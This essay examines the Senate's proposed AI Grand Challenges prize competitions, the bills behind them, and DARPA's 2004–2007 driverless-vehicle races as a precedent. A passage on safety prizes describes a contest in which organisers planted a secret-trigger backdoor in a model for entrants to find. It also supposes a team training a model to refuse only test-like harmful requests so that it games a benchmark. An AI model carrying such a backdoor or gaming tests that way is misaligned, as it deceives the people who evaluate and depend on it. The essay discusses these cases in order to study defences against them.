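# DARPA's driverless-vehicle races as a model for the Senate's proposed AI Grand Challenges

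## What the Senate roadmap proposed and what Congress has done since

AI Grand Challenges are a proposed series of US government prize competitions, each with a specific, measurable goal in artificial intelligence research or use. Four senators recommended them on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page policy document known as the roadmap. The senators were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Several bills to create such competitions have followed, but none has become law.

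The usual precedent for the idea is a series of races for driverless vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds risky long-range research, held them in 2004, 2005 and 2007. It offered cash to teams whose vehicles could complete a course, but no vehicle finished the first race.

### Prizes and grants

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises to whoever meets a stated goal and pays only for the result. With a grant, the sponsor pays before the work begins, based on a proposal. The federal government usually supports university research through grants.

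A prize shifts most of the financial risk from the agency to the competitors. When an agency awards a $1 million grant, the laboratory it selects keeps the money even if its idea fails. If ten laboratories compete for a $1 million prize instead, the nine that lose must absorb their own costs. If all ten fail, the agency keeps the prize money but still pays for the judging and testing. Grant reviewers can also back a promising hunch, whereas a prize needs a success metric, a measure published in advance that judges use to score the entries and choose a winner.

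A "grand challenge" can offer either grants or prizes. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in global health, which began in 2003, give grants to researchers with good proposals. In the Senate proposal, the phrase mostly means prizes, but one of the two bills behind it also allows grants.

### One item in a long list

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three briefings for colleagues in the summer of 2023 and nine forums that autumn, with more than 150 experts in all. In their roadmap, they set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, a figure they took from an earlier national commission. They also asked the Appropriations Committee to help draft emergency spending to close the gap until that goal is met. They listed "AI Grand Challenge" programs among their priorities for the emergency money but did not specify an amount for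 them.

The senators wanted the programs to build on similar successful ones at DARPA, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health, and at XPRIZE, a private organisation that runs large technology prizes. The programs would focus on uses of AI that would "fundamentally transform the process of science, engineering, or medicine", and on foundational work on secure and efficient software and hardware design. For details, the senators pointed to two bills then before the Senate, the AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) and section 202 of the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178). Rounds and Heinrich had themselves introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act two weeks earlier, with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat.

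The item names DARPA but doesn't mention the vehicle races. DARPA has run challenges in several other fields, and press coverage linked the senators' proposal to driverless cars. The link is still fair. When the sponsors of the AI Grand Challenges Act reintroduced it in 2026, the Office of Senator Cory Booker cited as precedents the eighteenth-century search for a way to measure longitude at sea, the early aviation prizes, and competitions in the early 2000s that sped up "the development of autonomous vehicle technology". The last example almost certainly refers to DARPA's races.

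The roadmap item combines two kinds of competition that need different judging. A prize for using AI rewards a result in another field, such as a more accurate cancer test or a better battery material, which judges can test without knowing how the software behind it works. A prize for research on AI rewards progress in understanding or building AI systems, such as a reliable method for explaining why a system gave a particular answer. To assess that method, judges must first agree on what a correct explanation looks like. The senators' first area of focus is the use of AI, and their second is the security and efficiency of computing rather than the behaviour of AI models. Elsewhere in the same list, they asked for work on transparency and explainability as part of a general research program across government, but only the bills proposed prizes for those subjects.

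### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The current text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across most of science and engineering, a year to set up an AI Grand Challenges Program, which it would then run.

The Foundation would act under the federal prize authority, section 24 of the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, which lets US agencies run prize competitions. Booker's office counts hundreds of federal competitions in the past 15 years. The Foundation already has the authority to offer a prize for AI research without a new law, but the bill would require it to offer one by a deadline and with a minimum amount of prize money.

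To choose a problem for a competition, the Foundation's director would have to consult the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and ask for public input. Consulting DARPA, whose record inspired the scheme, would be optional. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024* (2024), the sponsors' summary of the earlier version, listed DARPA among the bodies that the Foundation was to consult. The director would then use Challenge.gov, the government's website for such contests, to publish a "specific and well-defined" problem statement, targets, success metrics and the procedure for checking entries. Judges could come from the private sector. Within 60 days of an award, the director would have to send Congress a report on the winning entry and its benefits to the United States.

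Each winner would receive at least $1 million in cash, so a competition with three winners would cost at least $3 million. The director could also award prizes above $50 million, on the terms the federal prize authority sets for awards of that size. To collect a prize, a company would have to be incorporated and have its main place of business in the United States, and an individual, alone or on a team, would have to be a citizen or permanent resident.

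The Foundation would have to open one particular challenge within a year, on one or more of the deadliest forms of cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. The stated aim is to increase the total of quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. That is a sensible public goal, but it is hard to use for choosing a winner. Judges can score a detection program against stored scans within days, but they can't observe extra years of life until patients have lived them. The director would have to find a quicker measure and hope that it tracks the gain in quality-adjusted life years.

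The bill has 16 categories of challenge, 15 of which are fields such as energy, agriculture, manufacturing and disaster preparedness. Research on AI itself falls mainly under the last, a "cross-cutting" category covering safety, robustness, privacy, bias, tracing where content came from, and interpretability (the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs). The bill reserves no share of the prizes for that category, so a director could meet all the bill's obligations without holding a competition on AI safety.

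The bill also contains no appropriation, although the roadmap item was a request for funding. The Foundation could ask for and accept money from other agencies, state, local and tribal governments, companies and nonprofit organisations. Otherwise it would have to fund the prizes from its existing budget or wait for Congress to appropriate money separately. Because the AI companies best able to sponsor a prize are also among the most likely to enter, the bill forbids the director to consider such support when choosing winners.

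### Section 202 of the Future of AI Innovation Act

The current version of the other bill is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), now numbered S. 3952. Young introduced it on February 26, 2026, with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. Much of the bill concerns voluntary standards and testing for AI systems. Section 202 would divide the work of grand challenges among several agencies instead of giving it to one.

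The White House science office and a committee of agencies would draw up a list of priorities and revise it every year. That office, DARPA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others would each select challenges, so DARPA has a firmer role here than in Booker's bill. The Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation could then hold competitions if Congress appropriates money for them. The same clause lets them use challenge-based acquisitions instead of prizes, in which an agency poses a problem and buys from a supplier that solves it. They could also make any other research investment the head of the agency thinks appropriate, which could include an ordinary grant.

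Section 202 would require less than the AI Grand Challenges Act. It has no minimum prize and no cancer competition, and it would expire after five years. The White House office "may" establish the program, although a later line calls it "required", which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. Unlike Booker's bill, the section would require Congress's auditors to study whether federal prizes work.

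Its 14 suggested priorities also lean further towards research on AI itself. They include "safety and controls" for AI applications, ways to prevent malicious use, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace which computations inside a trained model produce its outputs. Another is a fundamental understanding of advanced AI, including how to control and steer it. The list also includes detecting fentanyl at the border and designing ship propulsion systems. It is so broad that it gives little guidance about which problems suit a prize and leaves the choice to the agencies.

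### From 2024 to the end of 2026

Neither bill passed in the Congress that produced the roadmap. The AI Grand Challenges Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 1, 2024, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* shows no later action. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA), who led the House's AI task force, introduced a companion bill in September. It never moved past referral to the House Science Committee, according to LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024*. The Future of AI Innovation Act got further. The Commerce Committee reported it, with amendments, on December 18, 2024, and it went onto the Senate's calendar the same day, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The Senate never voted on it in the roughly two weeks left in that Congress.

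The sponsors reintroduced both bills in February 2026. Lieu and Obernolte again sponsored the House version of the AI Grand Challenges Act, now H.R. 7434, and Obernolte sits on the House Science Committee, which would have to approve it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee met on June 25 to vote on AI legislation. It approved ten AI bills, each with at most one vote against. They included an AI security bill from Obernolte and the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data and which the four senators had also endorsed in their roadmap. The AI Grand Challenges Act was not on the agenda. The lopsided votes make partisan resistance to AI research bills an unlikely explanation for the omission, but the committee's record gives no reason for it.

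By then the idea was also part of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The bill would mainly set audit and transparency rules for the developers of the most advanced models and bar, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists both the AI Grand Challenges Act and S. 3952 among the bills it incorporates. Its prize provision, section 422, largely uses the wording of S. 3952. It keeps the same 14 priorities and the five-year limit but omits the $1 million minimum and the cancer competition.

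Obernolte and Trahan's draft requires the White House science office to set up a prize program, using "shall" where S. 3952 has "may". It would also move the prizes into that single program, leaving the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation with only challenge-based purchases and other research investments. Section 422, like the AI Grand Challenges Act, contains no appropriation.

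The prize provision was part of a draft that also contained controversial measures. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On July 23 Obernolte and his allies introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. The bill takes up the regulatory part, with audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

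Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. There is no sign that the prize bills moved between then and early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill still pending then expires. To try again, sponsors must reintroduce their bills and start over in committee, as they did after 2024. Their remaining chance this year is to attach the text to a larger bill that Congress must pass before it adjourns.

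President Trump opened another route to AI prizes in November 2025, when he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. The order provides for agencies to use prize competitions and other coordinated funding to bring private companies into that research. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced that the National Science Foundation, which Booker's bill would put in charge of AI prizes, was joining the mission. The mission's prizes would be for using AI in science, however, and they too depend on Congress for funding, because a president's order cannot appropriate money.

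## The case for prizes, built on DARPA's vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

Supporters of AI prizes cite DARPA's vehicle races because the entrants improved so quickly. In March 2004 the best driverless vehicle covered about seven and a half miles of desert. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course of mock city streets among moving traffic. DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three races, less than it spent staging the 2005 race alone. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the prizes caused, because DARPA had funded driverless-vehicle research for two decades before the first race.

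### Why DARPA chose driverless vehicles

In 1999 Congress gave DARPA the power to award cash prizes for research and prototypes with possible military uses. That year the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, had recommended that federal agencies experiment with prizes. DARPA was early, since most of the federal prizes that existed in 2009 were authorised by Congress in 2003 or later, according to Stine's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2009).

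The law limited DARPA's use of prizes. By the time of the races, the agency could award up to $10 million a year and needed a senior Pentagon official's approval for any competition worth more than $1 million. Its authority to award prizes would end on September 30, 2007, unless Congress renewed it.

Amato, in *Jump-Starting Innovation*, traces the subject of the races to a few lines in a different act of Congress, the defence authorisation bill for 2001, which set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had chosen ground vehicles in 2003, after reviewing the Academy's study and consulting military leaders. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) recalled that it had wanted driverless vehicles to take over dangerous work such as supply convoys, and had hoped to attract people from outside the usual defence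 contractors.

### The three races

The 2004 race ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours with no human help. DARPA's *Rules* promised no government contract and provided for further races until a team won or DARPA's authority to award prizes expired. DARPA had expected perhaps six teams but received 106 applications. Fifteen vehicles started. One hit a fence, another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush, and several never moved. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle got the furthest before it took a hairpin turn too fast. DARPA kept the $1 million and the next day announced a second race.

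DARPA doubled the prize for the October 2005 race, and 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. Its staff watched the teams' videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles at a speedway before choosing 23 for the race. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start, from a computer file of 2,935 points with the track width and speed limit at each. The vehicles therefore did not have to plan their own routes, but they had to find the road and avoid obstacles through tunnels, more than 50 sharp turns and a narrow mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side.

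Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in six hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the first of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles. A team from Metairie, Louisiana, came fourth. The fifth finisher, a huge truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight on DARPA's orders and exceeded the ten-hour limit. At least 21 of the 23 vehicles went further than any vehicle had in 2004.

In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a former air base in Victorville, California, and called it the Urban Challenge. Vehicles had six hours to drive 60 miles of streets while obeying traffic rules and dealing with other cars. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged the event with copies of the California driver handbook. Of the 35 teams in the qualifying rounds, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, Stanford's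 Junior $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin $500,000.

After Congress declined to extend DARPA's prize authority, the agency planned to give the winners trophies instead of money, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice by Princeton University's team, PAVE. The Register (2006) reported that Kenneth Krieg, a Pentagon under secretary, then approved the cash.

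### How Stanley drove 132 miles

DARPA had told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course. Stanford's team, led by the AI researcher Sebastian Thrun, therefore treated the race as a software problem and worked with Volkswagen's researchers to adapt a Volkswagen off-roader. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains how the team solved it.

Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. As the car moved, the software combined the scans into a map of small squares. It marked a square as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. This test often failed because flat ground could look like a wall if the computer misjudged the car's tilt by even less than half a degree. In the team's data, the software wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as blocked.

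The engineers noticed that this error grew with the time between two scans, so they modelled it as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance proportional to that time. Under this model, a height difference between two scans was stronger evidence of an obstacle the closer together in time the scans were taken.

The software learned the settings for this model from human driving. As a person drove over clear ground, the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings to best match those labels. The labels were crude, since much of the desert beside the track was also flat, but the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002% in a separate test.

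The lasers' range limited the car to about 25 miles an hour, and the team thought it would need to reach 35, so it used a camera to look farther ahead. The software took a patch of ground that the lasers had just found clear, learned its colours, and searched the image for similar colours up to 70 metres away. It updated the colours constantly and could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. Colour is an unreliable sign of safe ground, so the team used the camera only to control speed. When the software found no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour. Another program slowed the car when the ground shook it too hard, using limits learned from a human driver on rough tracks.

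Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera the car would have taken about seven hours and five minutes and might have lost to Carnegie Mellon. They also give much of the credit to testing. A human had to intervene about once a mile in December 2004, but only once every 20 miles by July 2005. The car drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure.

DARPA wanted the contest to encourage teams to integrate their technology into a working vehicle. Researchers can publish a better sensor or algorithm without making it work with the rest of a vehicle, but to win the race a team had to keep everything working together for seven hours.

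### What supporters conclude

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has made the most detailed case for federal AI prizes. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, argue that prizes let an agency set more ambitious goals because it generally pays only for success. They add that contests are open to people who would never get through the paperwork for a government contract, and that an agency can compare entries in a realistic test before it buys anything. Contestants also form professional networks that last beyond the event.

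The races offer evidence for each of these claims. DARPA found that teams' scores in the 2005 qualifying event closely tracked their results in the desert, so the event was measuring relevant ability. It also published every team's technical paper, which let competitors learn from one another. Lt. Col. Scott Wadle, DARPA's liaison to the Marine Corps, credited the first race with creating a community that included students, off-road racers and "backyard mechanics".

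Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 federal prize competitions from 2010 to 2020. Their prizes totaled about $243 million, roughly 0.02% of federal research and development spending in those years. Only 71 of them, worth $21 million, focused on AI. The average prize fund was about $300,000, both overall and for the AI competitions, which is less than a third of what the AI Grand Challenges Act would pay each winner. Most of this record therefore comes from contests much smaller than those the senators propose.

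Federal agencies have made more use of such contests since then. CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation* counts 27 competitions on AI and cybersecurity in 2024, worth $36 million, compared with 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. But the 2020 figures match Crawford and Wulkan's count for AI alone, so part of the increase may come from adding cybersecurity contests to the 2024 total.

CSET's Crawford and Wulkan do not want prizes to replace grants. They consider prizes best suited to applied work on early-stage technology, and warn that competitions take staff to run, may not attract well-resourced organisations and may produce no solution. For research on trust in AI and on explaining its decisions, where measures are "somewhat abstract", they suggest competitions for written proposals. One such contest offered $75,000 in stages to teams with successful proposals, and they call this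 money a "preliminary grant". Their argument for paying only for results is thus much stronger for uses of AI than for research on trust and explanation.

CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, written after President Trump's order of November 2025, makes the bolder claim that contests rarely fail, because even one without a winner sets a benchmark for later work. By that standard, almost no contest could fail. The 2004 race did set a useful benchmark, but largely because DARPA was ready to pay for another race.

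### Who paid for the races

The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize, and it would have owed nearly all of the $7.8 million even if every vehicle had broken down at the start. The money went to contractors, site visits, environmental surveys, tracking equipment and 30 pickup trucks to follow the competitors. Roughly 100 government employees also helped, and DARPA did not list their pay among its expenses.

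The teams bore heavy costs too. The Register reported that the most successful vehicles cost well over $1 million each and relied on equipment donated by suppliers. If the five finishers of 2005 all spent that much, together they spent more than twice the prize. Stanford's team had about 50 people and backers including Volkswagen, Intel and a venture capital firm. Small teams could enter, but they rarely had comparable resources. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) describes a team from Kokomo, Indiana, whose sponsors for the 2007 contest included an Italian bistro, and observes that the better-funded cars drove better.

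Supporters can fairly answer that the public still got a bargain. The 43 teams in the 2005 qualifying event had more than 1,000 members, so DARPA spent less than $10,000 per member, including the prize. A conventional program could not have hired that many engineers for that amount. But the saving was DARPA's, and it depended on sponsors and volunteers who contributed money and work for a chance at publicity as well as cash.

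By 2007 DARPA had begun to supplement prizes with grants. It gave 11 teams up to $1 million each before the race, according to PAVE. Those grants could have totaled three times the $3.5 million in prizes. For its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws, DARPA also gave each of the seven finalists $750,000 to build a system for the final.

The grants weaken the claim that a prize alone drew the best work, since the 2007 teams faced a harder task with more help. But they do not refute the case for competitions, because teams without grants, such as Princeton's, could still qualify for the same final, and the judges applied the same rules to everyone. A sponsor can pay for some of the preparation and still choose the winner through a public test. Of the two Senate bills, only the Future of AI Innovation Act provides for grants as well as prizes.

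### The debt to earlier research

DARPA had funded driverless vehicles through ordinary contracts since the 1980s. It paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled test vehicle built by a defence contractor, and supported Navlab, a series of self-driving vans and cars at Carnegie Mellon. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge a "long history of research on road finding" and cite Carnegie Mellon researchers who had trained neural networks to steer and written software to follow roads by colour. They compare their use of human driving as training data to that earlier work. The system that passed messages between Stanley's programs also came from Carnegie Mellon, the Stanley team's main rival.

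Stanley, the winning car, could not drive in traffic, although Thrun and colleagues point out that several research teams had shown impressive results in traffic during the 1990s. DARPA had designed the race so that cars would not need this ability, and officials stopped a slower vehicle whenever a faster one had to pass.

This makes it hard to judge the prize's additionality, meaning the progress that would not have happened, or not so soon, without it. Stanford's team formed in July 2004, after the first race. By December 1 its car had driven the first 8.5 miles of the 2004 course, further than any competitor had gone in the race. That is impressive for a new team, but it also suggests that much of the necessary knowledge already existed.

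Supporters would reply that two decades of contracts had produced the parts but no vehicle that could drive 132 miles across a desert. The timing favours them, since Stanley had six serious failures while covering nearly all of the 2004 course in July 2005, then completed the new course three months later with none. But sensors and computers were also improving, and nobody tested what DARPA would have achieved by spending the same money on grants. Most plausibly, the prize sped up the work of combining and testing existing methods, and could do so because earlier public funding had developed them.

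### From the desert to robotaxis

Although the 2005 race paid only for first place, one of its most valuable results came from a team that lost. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, covered only 26 miles, but it had built a sensor for the race that spun 64 lasers to scan in every direction. Velodyne, the loudspeaker company behind the team, began selling the sensor, and Boss and Junior both carried one when they took the top two places in 2007.

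People moved from the races into industry as well. *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) has 25 authors, including Thrun, Anthony Levandowski, Dmitri Dolgov and Jesse Levinson. Google started its self-driving car project under Thrun in 2009, and hired Levandowski, Dolgov and Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive. In April 2025 Waymo's parent, Alphabet, reported that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Levinson co-founded Zoox, another robotaxi company.

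Robotaxis took many more years and billions of dollars of private investment, so the races were not solely responsible for them. DARPA conceded in 2014 that the races' effect "isn't easy to quantify". Supporters put more weight on how the races changed expectations. William "Red" Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team, said in Electronic Design's *Boss Collects 2 Million Paycheck DARPA Urban Challenge* that once people's idea of what is possible changes, "it never goes back". Google hired people from the top two teams within two years of the final, which is good evidence for this view. A wealthy company had learned from the races that the problem was worth attempting and whom to hire.

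The military got much less of what it wanted, and fell far short of making one-third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Neither of the examples of progress that DARPA gave in early 2014 was a combat vehicle in wide use. One was a driverless truck that Oshkosh, TerraMax's maker, had developed for the Marines, and the other was continuing work on smaller Marine vehicles by a company that had finished the Urban Challenge.

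DARPA's own aims for the 2005 race were narrower, and it achieved them. It wanted to speed up the technology, demonstrate it at useful speeds and attract new people. But a demonstration does not oblige an army to buy anything, and DARPA had offered the winners no contract. Crawford and Wulkan advise agencies to plan for purchases when they design a contest, and the Cyber Grand Challenge shows what that can achieve. The Pentagon gave the winner of that contest, a program called Mayhem, an $8 million contract to prepare it for use and in 2020 a $45 million contract to install it on military networks.

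## The case against prizes for AI research

Most objections to AI prizes come from economists and historians who have studied prizes in other fields. Many of these objections appear in the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007), written after Congress asked the Foundation to start offering prizes and seek advice on how to run them. The council called its lists of strengths and weaknesses "hypotheses to be tested" because few people had studied how prizes work in practice. The evidence has improved since then but remains limited.

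### Goals that judges can check

A prize depends on a good measure of success. DARPA had a clear one, since anyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed the desert. Much AI research lacks one, especially research on safety and interpretability. Researchers don't agree on how to determine whether a system will behave well in situations that nobody has tested, or whether an explanation of its reasoning is true.

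*Innovation inducement prizes*, a literature review by the MIT economist Williams, finds widespread agreement that prizes usually can't support basic research, because a sponsor can't describe a discovery before someone makes it. The National Research Council also thought prizes might suit basic research less well than grants do.

A sponsor can always invent a score, but entrants will then work to maximise it. Suppose a prize goes to the AI model that refuses the most harmful requests on a published test. A team could win by training its model to refuse anything that resembles the test questions, and the model might still help a criminal who phrased the request differently. Challenge Works, an organisation that runs prizes, describes a 2018 economic model in which entrants competing only for a prize neglect any quality that the rules don't measure.

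Even a simple product can meet a prize's technical requirements and then sell poorly. Williams writes that a group of electric utilities offered $30 million in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical requirements the next year, but its refrigerator sold poorly, and many observers blamed the high price. Most of the money depended on sales of 250,000 units, so Whirlpool never collected it. Adding requirements can also make a prize too hard to win. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and be usable after two hours' training. Nobody claimed the prize, and one policy expert whom Williams cites blames the number of conditions.

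Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint about AI on September 11, 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they declared that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Although their declaration concerns benchmarks rather than prizes, it is a useful parallel because a computer can check a mathematical proof with near certainty, and the medalists' objection applies even when the proof is correct. Judges of AI safety research would have the same problem with much less reliable checks.

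The difficulty of judging entries is a weaker objection when the organisers can plant the answer themselves. *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 proposal by Delaney, cites a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They gave a model a backdoor, which made it behave differently when its input contained a secret trigger, and challenged entrants to find the trigger. Judging was easy because the organisers knew the answer. However, a method that finds the kind of flaw organisers think to plant may not find one that a model picks up by accident.

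If no such test exists, a sponsor can ask a panel of experts to choose the winner. That takes more of the experts' time, and Delaney warns that entrants may learn to please the judges instead of doing better work. In *Governing Innovation Prizes*, Burstein and Murray (2014) defend prizes more broadly, arguing that a sponsor can use one to organise people around a technological goal before all the uncertainties are resolved. But a sponsor that keeps changing the rules will lose the trust of teams that have already spent money on meeting them.

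These replies suggest that prizes could work for some safety problems. But prizes don't help a sponsor reward someone who discovers a danger that nobody had thought to look for, while a grant can support that kind of work. Because the AI Grand Challenges Act requires a precise problem statement for every competition, the National Science Foundation would face this difficulty whenever it chose a safety topic.

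### Who can afford to enter

The National Research Council warned that making entrants pay for the work up front could keep out people without money to spare. Williams adds that academics may be able to compete only if a grant or a company already supports related research. In AI, computing power can be a large part of the cost, and universities often lack it while the biggest companies have plenty.

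Suppose 20 equally good teams each spend $300,000 to compete for a $1 million prize, and one of them is sure to win. Each team has a one-in-20 chance, so its expected winnings are $50,000, and on average it loses $250,000 by entering. A university group with no spare money can't afford that risk, however good its ideas are, but a company can, especially if it also expects publicity or customers.

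Some people enter contests even though they may not recover what they spend. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, studied a $10 million prize for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They interviewed teams, organisers and sponsors, watched the main events and surveyed participants during the contest. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. The entrants included start-ups, families and high-school students, mostly funded by themselves, friends and relatives. Many said that winning wasn't a significant motive, and that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun.

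A prize can attract people who would never apply for a federal grant. The National Research Council considered this the main reason to offer prizes, rather than saving taxpayers' money. But the motives that drew entrants to the car contest, such as a family's enjoyment of building a car, may not be enough for a research group that has to pay for months of computing time.

The sponsor can reduce this problem by giving some teams grants, as DARPA did before the 2007 race. It could also limit how much computing power an entry may use, so that a large company couldn't win just by spending more. A limit works for some tasks, such as finding a flaw in a small model, but it would exclude research on behaviour that appears only in the largest models, to which outsiders have little access anyway.

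### Duplicated work and secrecy

The sponsor in the example pays $1 million and gets $6 million of work (20 × $300,000). Supporters call this leverage. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) guess that the average large prize attracts two to ten times its value in private money. They had not checked the figures behind that guess, and they suspect that researchers study successful contests more often than failures.

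Critics also count the losing teams' costs. If 20 teams each spend $300,000 competing for a $1 million prize, the winner gains $700,000 and the other 19 lose a total of $5.7 million. The prize only moves money from the sponsor to the winner, so society uses $6 million of work to get one solution. If any one of the teams could have found that solution alone, $5.7 million of the work was wasted.

Zorina Khan, an economic historian whose work Kudymowa and colleagues discuss at length, objects to government prizes in particular. She argues that a government should care about the losers' costs, even if a private sponsor may be happy to use the efforts of people it doesn't pay. Starr (2024), in *Dump The Prizes*, describes a foundation that offered one very large grant and received 750 applications. Starr thought each would take a week to complete, which adds up to about 15 years of senior staff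 time for the first round alone. Unlike the losing grant applicants, who have only paperwork to show for their effort, those who lose a research prize may still have a working invention.

Whether the extra work is wasted depends on how uncertain the problem is. Suppose each of the 20 teams has a 10% chance of solving it. If they all try the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution is still 10%. If their approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In that case the sponsor has paid for a wide search, and most of the failed attempts were not wasted.

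Some evidence suggests that real contests work this way. Challenge Works summarises a study of 9,661 software competitions by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, who found that adding competitors worsened the average entrant's performance but raised the chance of an exceptional solution. The second effect was larger for problems that drew on several kinds of knowledge, while for simpler problems the extra competitors did more harm than good. A sponsor with a simple problem should therefore limit entry, perhaps by choosing a shortlist, even though open entry is one of a prize's main attractions.

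Secrecy is a more serious problem for safety research. The National Research Council expected rivals to share less information, at least until a contest ended, whereas an agency can make sharing a condition of a grant. A team that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model would have a reason to keep it from other researchers until the judging was over. Teams would also gain nothing by telling rivals what didn't work, so they would repeat one another's failed experiments.

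However, the secrecy may be temporary. Kudymowa and colleagues describe research by Sigurdson that compared scientists who took part in the 2005 DARPA race with similar scientists who had not, more than 1,600 people in all. Over the next ten years, the participants' number of different co-authors per year rose by 31% relative to the others, and they published more often with people from other disciplines. Kudymowa and colleagues point out that more co-authors don't necessarily mean better research, but the result suggests that competing didn't make scientists permanently less willing to work together.

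Sponsors can also pay teams to share their work during the contest. Delaney suggests smaller awards for partial results, on condition that the teams share those results, and awards for promising failures. Duplicated work also has causes other than prizes. Williams notes that companies run wasteful races even when no prize is offered. AI companies already compete to build similar models while keeping many of their methods secret.

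### Small prizes beside large markets

The fourth objection is that $1 million, the minimum prize in the AI Grand Challenges Act, is very little money to the companies that do much of the leading AI research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $50 million in less than seven hours. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a company of that size is unlikely to change its research plans for a federal prize.

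If a company does enter, the prize may pay for work it would have done anyway. Williams gives the example of a $10 million prize for a fast, cheap way to read human genomes. Several firms were already investing in better methods before the sponsors announced the prize, so even a winning entry wouldn't have shown that the prize caused the advance. Nearly all of the roughly 200 prizes in a 2009 list by the consulting firm McKinsey had found a winner, but Williams considers this little evidence of their effect, since nobody knows how many of the same inventions would have appeared without them.

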